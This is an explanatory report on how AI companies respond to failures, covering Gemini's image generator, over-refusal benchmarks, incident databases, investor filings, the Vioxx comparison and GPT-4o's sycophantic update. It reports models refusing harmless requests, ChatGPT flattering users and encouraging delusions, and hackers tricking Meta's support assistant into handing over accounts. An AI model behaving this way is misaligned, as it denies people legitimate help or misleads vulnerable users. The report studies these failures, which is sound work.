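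Most of the rest recorded what other people did, such as how parents and lawmakers responded after pupils at a New Jersey school circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Others quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, which often blamed someone else. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of running articles by invented authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis prediction program that performed worse than advertised said hospitals could adjust it themselves.

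The official statements included Microsoft's apology for Tay and a report on a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly have denied these failures, and they promised to learn from them. But Richards and colleagues found that the companies disclosed nothing about what they had learned or would do differently.

The study tentatively found that organisations get more substantial responses than individuals do. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay abused Twitter users, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The two incidents may differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it agrees with the share-price studies, in which companies suffered most when they wronged people they did business with. An organisation is more likely than a Twitter user to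 be a partner or a large customer, and it has lawyers and a press office.

Individuals did better when the law protected them. In seven of the incidents with responses, a company had both built and run the system that harmed its users. Authorities used existing laws to hold the company to account in three of these incidents. In most of the others, the company did little beyond acknowledging the problem or temporarily switching off a feature. When another business had built its product on a large developer's language model, Richards and colleagues found no response from the developer.

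They warn that the database is not representative, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories and a handful of people submitted many of the reports. The count of five is also a poor measure of how often companies repair their products, because a company can fix a fault without announcing it, and editors who collect news articles may miss a statement on a company's website.

### How Google replaced one embarrassment with another

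In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to Gemini. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned it to avoid the mistakes earlier image generators had made, such as producing violent or sexual pictures. Google also wanted it to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. Researchers had found that the datasets behind such tools contained mostly white people and usually showed doctors as men.

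The tuning did not account for requests where a range of people made no sense. Users posted generated pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. Raghavan, a senior vice-president, called the images "embarrassing and wrong".

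The stereotypes Google was trying to avoid were a real problem, but their harm was spread across many images. A single picture of a male doctor misleads nobody, although millions of them may reinforce an assumption about who becomes a doctor. Reducing that harm would have required Google to check what the generator drew across many ordinary requests, including those where variety would be wrong, whereas it could avoid the familiar criticism just by making the people in its pictures look different from one another. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) concluded that Google had run into a second controversy while trying to avoid a public relations crisis over race and gender. In his own account, Raghavan said Google wanted the feature to work well for users all over the world, which is also a plausible commercial reason.

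Google's first repair was as blunt as its original correction. It stopped Gemini from drawing people at all, which prevented stereotypes and false history but also denied users every other picture of a person. Google seems to have fixed a text answer more narrowly. Gemini had told a user that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. After Elon Musk shared a screenshot, Gemini answered the question by describing Stalin's responsibility for millions of deaths.

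In a memo to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch procedures and more red-teaming, as well as a patch. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These changes could catch faults that no user had posted yet.

### How often models now refuse harmless requests

Repairs aimed at embarrassing output usually cause over-refusal, the second fault in Gemini's image generator. A developer that trains a model to avoid a subject, or filters requests about it, will also block some harmless requests.

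Models now wrongly refuse few everyday requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) tested three downloadable models on 100,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were probably right, because the sample may still have contained harmful requests.

Scientists have fared much worse. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* gave leading models requests about biological research at three levels of risk. The lowest-risk requests were designed to be legitimate. The table shows the share that four of the models refused.

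| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which already refused the dangerous ones and so left little room for improvement there. GPT-5.5 refused harmless requests more often than borderline ones, so it was probably reacting to something other than the danger. Gemini's low refusal figures are only partly good news, because it also complied with most of the riskiest requests.

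All four models have since been superseded, and many refusals now come from a separate filter that developers often put in front of the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models had almost reached the limit of what the older over-refusal tests can measure. But in a pool of 7,664 test requests, a filter stopped 794 before Claude Opus 5 could answer them, and 517 of those were labelled "harmless". The model itself refused another 790, so a test of the model alone would have missed half the refusals.

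Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how a company responds when its paying customers complain about such filters. Fable 5 passed flagged questions to an older model. At launch, Anthropic said the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

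*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by 7 August. The company rewrote its description of what the filter should allow, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. It then checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either medicine or a weapon. The repair took about two months and dealt with the cause. It helped people who could easily see the fault and take their money elsewhere.

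Another complaint about Fable 5 was harder to settle. Anthropic had added safeguards that made the model less useful for building rival frontier models, without telling users when they took effect. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. But in the apology, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to get around, so it would have to block more harmless requests until its filters improved.

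Later versions have eased the problem but not ended it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its filters still triggered more easily than Opus 5's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) says that Fable keeps its biology and cybersecurity filters. Organisations that need to work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

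A low rate of over-refusal can also distract from less visible faults. Anthropic reported very little over-refusal in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on topics that its usage policy covers, but some of their responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. The company dealt with this largely by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app. People who use the same model through another company's product may not benefit, because that company writes its own instructions.

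### Has "safety" come to mean protecting the brand?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI complain that companies use the word "safety" for something closer to public relations. The word covers both stopping a chatbot from telling an offensive joke and stopping it from helping to make a biological weapon, so a company can spend heavily on preventing offensive jokes and take credit for reducing catastrophic risk. The complaint rests on a version of Power's distinction between primary and secondary risk, and Google's image generator is an obvious example.

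The usual reply is that fixing embarrassing outputs prepares a company to prevent worse ones. On this view, a team that has written tests, built filters and won the authority to delay a launch over racist pictures can do the same for dangerous biological information, while a company that waited for a catastrophic risk to appear would have to start from nothing.

Two examples offer some support for the view that AI companies care about more than their image. OpenAI's test for overstepping grew out of the embarrassing break-in at Hugging Face, but it checks for a fault that could do far more damage in a more capable model. Anthropic kept its biology filters for the riskier requests even though they brought complaints and bad reviews. However, a manager who cared only about the brand might have kept them too, because news that Claude had helped someone make a biological weapon would hurt the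 company far more than any review.

*Saving Face* gives some reason to doubt that skills and tools spread easily from one problem to another. If they did, they should have spread from guessing gender to estimating age, which involves the same faces and often the same company's engineers. But the gap in age estimates was still large more than a year after Microsoft's repair. Methods may carry over even less well between more distant problems. For example, a filter that recognises questions about viruses will not detect a model that misreports its own work.

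A better version of the Gender Shades comparison could help settle the dispute. Suppose auditors find 60 faults of similar severity in several companies' models and divide them at random into three groups. They publish 20, report 20 privately to the companies, and keep the last 20 to themselves for six months. If the companies fix 16 of the published faults but only five in each of the other groups, they are mostly responding to publicity. If they fix 16 of the published faults, 15 of the privately reported ones and 12 of the undisclosed ones, they are also acting on private warnings and fixing faults that nobody told them about. The experiment would work only for milder faults, because auditors could not ethically keep quiet about one that might kill someone.

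For graver faults, the evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Most software teams keep a list of known faults that records how severe each one is and when it was reported and fixed. If a fault in the news gets fixed in a week while another with the same severity rating waits three months, managers are putting the brand first. Staff records could test the reply more directly, by showing whether the people who built filters for offensive output later worked on the risks of biological weapons or deceptive models, and whether they reused what they had built.

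## Which AI harms reach the press, the incident databases and company filings

AI companies seldom publish their internal lists of faults, so outsiders learn about most AI failures from the news. The incident databases also draw mainly on news reports, and researchers use the databases to check whether companies warn investors about the harm their products do. A harm that reporters never hear about will probably be missing from both the databases and this research.

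### Why some disasters make the news

We can learn more about news selection from natural disasters than from AI failures, because disaster researchers try to count the deaths whether or not a disaster makes the news. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) compared records of 5,212 disasters between 1968 and 2002 with the evening news on the main US television networks.

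The networks covered about 10% of the disasters. They covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Yet the average drought killed about 18,700 people, and the average volcanic disaster about 850.

Eisensee and Strömberg then estimated how many people each kind of disaster had to kill to have the same chance of coverage, allowing for when and where it happened and how many people it affected. A food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed in a volcanic disaster. A disaster in Africa had to kill 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe.

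The volcano figure is less exact than it looks. The model assumes that each doubling of the death toll raises the chance of coverage by the same amount. On that assumption, a food shortage needs about 15 doublings, or nearly four million deaths, to be as likely to get coverage as a volcano that killed 100 people. The data included only 38 food shortages, which killed about 4,300 people each on average, so the figure extrapolates far beyond them. The general pattern is more reliable because it also appears in the plain coverage rates.

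Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, explained that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on" than earthquakes and volcanoes. An earthquake happens on a particular day and leaves collapsed buildings to film, while a famine worsens slowly and may never have a day when it becomes news.

Coverage also depends on what else is happening. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student in suburban Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. The US networks covered the shooting and not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. The networks had covered a similar storm a year earlier, when there was less other news, and its victims received relief.

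Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster during the Olympic Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of US relief. The Games do not change how much help the victims need, so they concluded that officials were responding to news coverage. If managers at AI companies behave in the same way, they will guard against failures that make the news and neglect some that do more harm.

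News outlets still favor sudden events, as they did in the age of evening television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Among disasters abroad, these sources paid more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

Gemini's message to the Michigan student was an ideal story by these standards. A chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people would give reporters no single event to describe. But nobody can calculate an equivalent of the volcano ratio for AI, because there is no independent count of AI harms to compare with news coverage.

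### How an incident gets into a database

Anyone can send a news report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. They include near misses as well as harm, and they require only an allegation. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that the database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026.

The AIAAIC Repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") also accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Taken literally, this excludes any harm that builds up gradually or stays secret.

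The OECD monitor uses a commercial service that automatically scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event and classifies the harm. Ledford (2025) explains in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that the monitor then takes its headline and summary from the article in each group that appeared on the most visited website. The monitor therefore describes events as large outlets see them.

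Automation lets the OECD monitor add entries much faster. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put its growth at about 330 reports a month, while the AI Incident Database grew by about 37 incidents a month between August 2024 and July 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 separate incidents across the three collections, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

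The monitor's own total would be a poor measure of harm because the monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not. Allmendinger and colleagues had to check each entry for actual harm before counting it.

### What the databases overlook

Ledford tested how well the databases record harm to workers. The OECD monitor linked workers to 600 incidents in the United States between January 2023 and the start of August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no label for workers. Ledford therefore searched all 721 incidents it then held for words such as "hiring" and "scheduling", read the results, and found 57 in which AI had affected people's work.

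The monitor classed 35% of its worker incidents as future threats, and 70% of those in the arts and entertainment. Ledford left out of the count of 57 any harms that had not happened, so these figures do not mean that the monitor found ten times as much harm.

Worker incidents in the monitor were also concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. It recorded few or no worker incidents in construction, food or hospitality. The figures don't show whether AI does little harm in those industries or reporters pay more attention to actors than to hotel cleaners.

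The way reporters describe an event can keep it out of the incident databases. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok give the example of the plunge in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024. The International Monetary Fund linked the plunge to algorithmic trading, but it was missing from the AI incident database they examined. A likely reason is that reporters treated it as a story about markets rather than AI.

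The over-representation of large, English-speaking companies is harder to measure. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings. This may be because reporters watch them closely or because they have so many users. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often smaller companies' products fail without anyone reporting it.

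Some harms never reach a reporter because nobody notices them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are widely spread, so the records depend entirely on reports from the people affected. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program was involved.

### Why a rising count does not prove rising harm

The AI Incident Database more than doubled in size between August 2024 and July 2026. AI may well have done more harm in that time, since more people were using it for more things. But the database also grows faster when reporters take more interest in AI or editors have more time to process submissions.

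Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms in one year. Reporters cover 5% of them, and the editors of an incident database record half of those, for a total of 25 incidents. The next year AI causes 900 harms, but reporters cover 8% and the editors record three-quarters of those, for a total of 54. Recorded incidents more than doubled while actual harms fell by 10%.

A falling count would be just as hard to interpret, because the press may stop reporting a type of harm once it is no longer new. News outlets probably won't cover the five-hundredth lawyer to cite court cases that a chatbot invented, though the first was widely reported.

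The rules for counting incidents are another problem. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database in treating an ongoing episode as one incident. Under this rule, all of Grok's sexualised images could count as one incident, while two minor Tesla crashes would count as two. Sidhu and colleagues list two related questions as unsolved: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model does to many people.

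### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies must disclose their material risks in annual reports and update them each quarter. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies can also announce important events in separate current reports. Investors can sue companies over misleading statements, and regulators can fine them, so the warnings in these filings are more credible than those in a blog post.

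The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, as Allmendinger and colleagues report. The title of its study lists reputation first, ahead of cybersecurity and regulation. Microsoft warned in 2018 that problems with AI in its products "may result in reputational harm or liability".

In another count, the Autonomy Institute found that 380 S&P 500 companies had added or expanded a description of AI as a material risk in their 2025 filings. At least 100 mentioned bias, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings*.

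Smaller companies have followed. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched the annual reports of more than 7,000 US companies and found that the share mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. But the 2024 reports contained an average of only 2.7 sentences on AI risk, and many of the warnings were generic. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their own business. This suggests that some companies were following a trend rather than describing a danger they had identified.

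### Comparing the warnings with the harm

Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether these warnings covered the harm that AI systems did. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in at least one incident. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. A second model and a person each checked samples of its work. The person classified 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, and agreed with Claude in nearly all cases.

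The researchers then checked whether each company's filings had warned of the type of risk behind its incident. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. Meta's annual report in January had warned about weaknesses in its AI systems, so the researchers counted the risk type as disclosed, whether or not the warning mentioned Instagram or the support assistant.

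To see whether companies changed their warnings after an incident, the researchers needed filings from both before and after it. This reduced the 9,001 incidents to 1,901:

| Did the company's filings mention the risk type? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

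In half of the incidents, the company harmed someone in a way that its filings did not mention even as a possibility. Gemini's message to the student is in the first row, and the Turkish media incident is in the last.

The results differ sharply between kinds of harm. System failures are incidents in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or is successfully attacked. Representational harms are stereotyped or abusive portrayals of groups of people. Social system harms damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power, rather than an identifiable person. The table shows how often filings omitted the risk type both before and after the incident.

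| Kind of harm | Incidents | Missing from filings before 2024 | Missing from filings, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 46% | 19% |
| Representational harms | 203 | 85% | 3% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 99% | 96% |

Over the whole period, filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures and 2% of social system harms. Disclosure has barely improved for social system harms, but it has improved quickly for the other two kinds of harm. The share of all incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

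Companies rarely seem to add AI risk warnings in response to their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company first warned about a type of AI risk, only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first three months of 2024. Companies probably added the warnings because AI had become a standard subject for annual reports.

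When a company had already disclosed a type of risk, an incident seldom led it to say more about that risk. The company left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it made changes that added nothing about the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

### How far to trust the comparison

A company that warns about many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents within each year. Earlier filings would have covered 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms by luck alone, but they actually covered 62% and 1%. Luck therefore explains much of the coverage of system failures, but not why companies so rarely warned about social system harms.

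The gap also isn't due to different companies causing different kinds of harm. Among the 13 companies involved in both kinds, the share covered by earlier filings was 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for social system harms, compared with 61 points in the whole sample. Alphabet's earlier filings covered 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

The choice of categories matters more. When the researchers used seven broad risk types instead of 24, the share of social system harms missing from filings dropped from 98% to 58%. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counted as a warning about damage to public information. The researchers have good reason to separate the two, because a user who gets a wrong answer can complain or leave, but the public cannot. Even with the broad types, filings missed 42% of all incidents.

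In another respect, the method favors companies, because it counts general statements as disclosure. The researchers had two AI models check 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both beforehand and afterward. Each model found that the matching passage described the harm in 89 of them. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general statement, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", so a stricter test would have found more gaps.

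The sample also leaves out most AI incidents, because in 6,771 of the 9,001, none of the companies involved files reports with the US securities regulator. Deliberate misuse, such as deepfake fraud, is the largest group in the full collection, at 43%, but makes up only 8% of the matched sample. The study also omits private companies such as OpenAI, although later studies can include Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly.

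The most important gap is that the study records companies' warnings about risks but not what incidents cost them. An incident may be missing from a company's filings because it cost the company nothing, because the company did not disclose the cost, or, for a very large company, because the loss was too small to be material. A $200 million loss would be a disaster for most firms, but investors in Amazon might not consider it material. Amazon had disclosed the risk type beforehand in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72, although some of these incidents plainly harmed the companies too.

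### How often companies mention the incident itself

Chincholikar and Chawla set a harder test than Allmendinger and colleagues did, by looking for the incident itself in the company's filings over the following 12 months. They started from 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026, but could match only 307 to a US-listed company. The records of another 398 named only an individual or an unspecified actor such as "scammers", so nobody could trace the harm to a company.

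| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence of it, such as a lawsuit | 3 |
| A general warning about AI risk | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm. The researchers had fixed their plan in advance. When they changed the time window, dropped the largest companies or used a second person's matching, between 92.5% and 99% of incidents still fell into the last two rows.

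Most of the few companies that disclosed anything had suffered a large loss or faced legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with its self-driving unit, Cruise. The severity of harm to people did not seem to affect disclosure, since filings also mentioned neither the incident nor its legal consequences in 95% of the 42 most severe cases. With only seven disclosures in total, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

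Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a company that did not disclose an incident did not necessarily break the law, because the law requires companies to disclose only what is material. Their figure of 1.3% is close to the 1.7% of incidents that companies reported themselves in the larger study, but the two samples overlap, so the results are only partly independent.

### Do share prices fall after AI incidents?

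Share prices could provide some of the missing information about costs, because investors can react to an incident even if the company never mentions it in its filings.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04% for five US banks and financial firms after AI incidents. Shares in the wider financial industry fell by 0.13% over three days.

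A loss of 21% is hard to believe. If it were typical, a bank worth $100 billion would lose $21 billion over a faulty AI system. The average losses after car recalls, data breaches and British regulators' penalties were all below 3%. Firms caught misstating their accounts lost more, but their investors had just learned that the published profits were false.

With so few firms, other bad news at the same time could account for most of the average. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that the firms with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them. They present this as an effect of the incidents, but the firms may already have been in trouble, in which case their shares could have been falling anyway. The study is reasonable evidence that investors sometimes react to bad news about AI, but the 21% figure is no guide to how much a company should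 expect to lose.

A 2026 study by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors who read the warning may have allowed for some chance of an incident, as they did with frequent car recalls. Or the companies that disclose AI risks may mostly be so large that a single incident hardly affects their value. The second explanation is plausible because eight companies accounted for 87% of the disclosed incidents in the larger study of filings.

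### Do companies fear what the press reports?

All 169 social system harms missing from filings were in public databases, mostly because a journalist had written about them. Companies still rarely warned investors about this kind of harm, although adding a sentence to an annual report costs almost nothing. The most likely reason is that they did not expect such harm to cost them much even when it became public. If so, the pressure failed at the fifth step, the loss of trust, after the harm had been discovered and publicized.

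The same explanation fits fraud, where the risk type was missing from company filings in 42% of cases. The victims of deepfake advertisements and other fraud are mostly third parties, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post.

When companies do give warnings, they often describe harm to themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 383 incidents involving unsafe or unreliable AI systems for which the company had disclosed the risk type. For 245 of them, the disclosures named only the company as harmed, through fines, lost sales or damage to its reputation. This doesn't show that managers care only about the company, because filings exist to inform investors and the rules encourage this focus.

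Filings are also weak evidence about reputation. Lawyers help to write them, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and a single sentence may cover fines, legal claims and lost trust together. Damage to public information, unlike discrimination, usually gives no one grounds for a legal complaint. Companies may therefore be leaving out social system harms because they don't expect lawsuits, because they don't expect to lose trust, or for both reasons. To find out, researchers would have to match the same incidents to later fines, lawsuits and changes in sales. If social system harms are as expensive as system failures, the filings understate the risk, and companies have more reason to prevent these harms than they seem to realise.

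These records cannot show how much harm AI does. A crash is easier to report than a gradual loss of trust in the news, so although the matched sample contains almost five times as many system failures as social system harms, we cannot conclude that system failures are five times as common or that they do more damage.

Eisensee and Strömberg could measure which disasters television ignored because other people had recorded the deaths. An equivalent for AI might be a regular survey asking a random sample of people whether an AI system had harmed them. If 300 of 10,000 said yes and only three of their cases had reached the press, researchers would have a first estimate of what the news leaves out. The survey would still miss people who did not know an AI system had harmed them.

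## Harms that are spread thin or arrive late

People harmed by a product often don't know it, because the harm looks like ordinary bad luck. Suppose ten million people use a product for a year, and 10,000 of them would have suffered some common misfortune anyway, such as a heart attack or a mental breakdown. If the product raises that risk by 5%, 10,500 of them suffer it instead. The product has caused 500 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any given case is 500 in 10,500, or about 4.8%.

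A reporter who interviewed 20 of these victims would on average meet about one whom the product had harmed, and would not know which one. A court in an ordinary civil case asks whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, and 4.8% falls far short of that. The difficulty comes from how common the misfortune already was, as the table shows for three products that each cause 500 extra cases:

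| Cases that would have happened anyway | Extra cases | Chance that the product caused a given case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 98% |

To find the extra cases, a researcher needs to know who used the product and how often the same harm occurred among similar people who didn't. Both groups have to be very large. With 100,000 people in each, the researcher should expect 105 cases among users and 100 among the others, but chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard would require about 6.4 million people in each group.

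The groups being compared also have to be alike. If the product's users were young and healthy enough to start with a 5% lower risk, the comparison would not show the effect. A company can avoid this by giving a new version to a random sample of its users first. AI companies already do this to find out which version people prefer, so they could in principle do it to look for harm too.

### Why doctors missed the danger of Vioxx

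The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck began selling in 1999, did this kind of harm. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, for whom a heart attack was not surprising.

In June 2000, about a year after the launch, Merck sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). But no patients had taken a placebo, so the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers who ran the trial suggested that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does (*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the dispute). Vioxx stayed on sale, with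 a warning on its label from April 2002.

In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial settled whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon, and 2,586 patients took either Vioxx or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx, against 26 on placebo. The extra risk appeared after 18 months of use. Merck withdrew the drug that September, by which time more than 80 million people had taken it.

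David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, told the US Senate in November 2004 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes among Americans, PBS reported. Graham based the estimate on the risks in Merck's own trials and thought that 30% to 40% of the victims had probably died, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). The estimate is rough because the true number depends on how many people took the drug, at what dose and for how long, but even the low end implies more than 26,000 deaths.

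A single doctor had almost no chance of noticing the extra heart attacks and strokes. At the rates in the placebo trial, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about 1.8 over the course of the trial, instead of 1.0 without the drug. The victims couldn't have known whether Vioxx was the cause either. About 26 of the 46 heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx would have happened anyway, so the chance that the drug had caused any particular one was about 44%.

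Doctors can report suspected side effects to a public database, but only if they suspect the drug. Patadia and colleagues found that the World Health Organization's database received its first report of a heart attack linked to Vioxx in late 2003. The reports reached the usual threshold for an alarm only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports. In 93% of them, the heart attack had happened before the withdrawal, but doctors and patients reported it only after the danger was public. Reports to the AI incident databases also depend on press attention.

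Ordinary medical records would have given an earlier warning. In the records of 30 million Europeans, Patadia and colleagues found a strong link between Vioxx and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not adjust for other differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't, so the early signal may have been partly an accident.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, dealt with this by checking whether individual British patients were more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure than in earlier three-month periods. This method showed a clear link in the first two years of data, while a conventional comparison between patients needed three years. In both studies, the researchers knew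 in hindsight which drug and which illness to examine.

### How delay protects the people who made the decision

In November 2007, eight years after launching Vioxx, Merck agreed to settle most of the lawsuits over the drug for $4.85 billion. Raymond Gilmartin, who was chief executive at the launch, had left in 2005.

Companies discount distant losses, and a manager who expects to have left by then may ignore them altogether. If a fifth of managers leave each year, only about a third of those who approved a product will still be there after five years, so most of the people who decided how careful to be will not have to explain the result.

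AI products also change much faster than drugs. Vioxx was the same chemical for five years, so researchers could combine data from all its users. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that pace, a chatbot would change seven times in the 18 months it took for Vioxx's risk to show. Someone who became ill after a year of use would not know which version to blame, and the company could truthfully say it had replaced them all.

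Frequent updates can also remove a fault before it does much damage. If a company published the date of each update, outsiders could compare users' health before and after it. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

### What OpenAI fixed quickly and what it fixed slowly

That update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The same tendency also led ChatGPT to encourage some users' delusions, but this was less obvious and took months to come to light.

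Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. They report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users, who preferred one called HH and were more likely to come back to it the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it praised users extravagantly and seemed too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the user trials and finished releasing HH on 25 April.

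Users began mocking the update immediately. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

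The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's Sam Altman had acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessor, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

There had already been signs of harm worse than flattery. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Over the following months, it told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would take down the internet. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died in April. The case became widely known when his parents sued in August.

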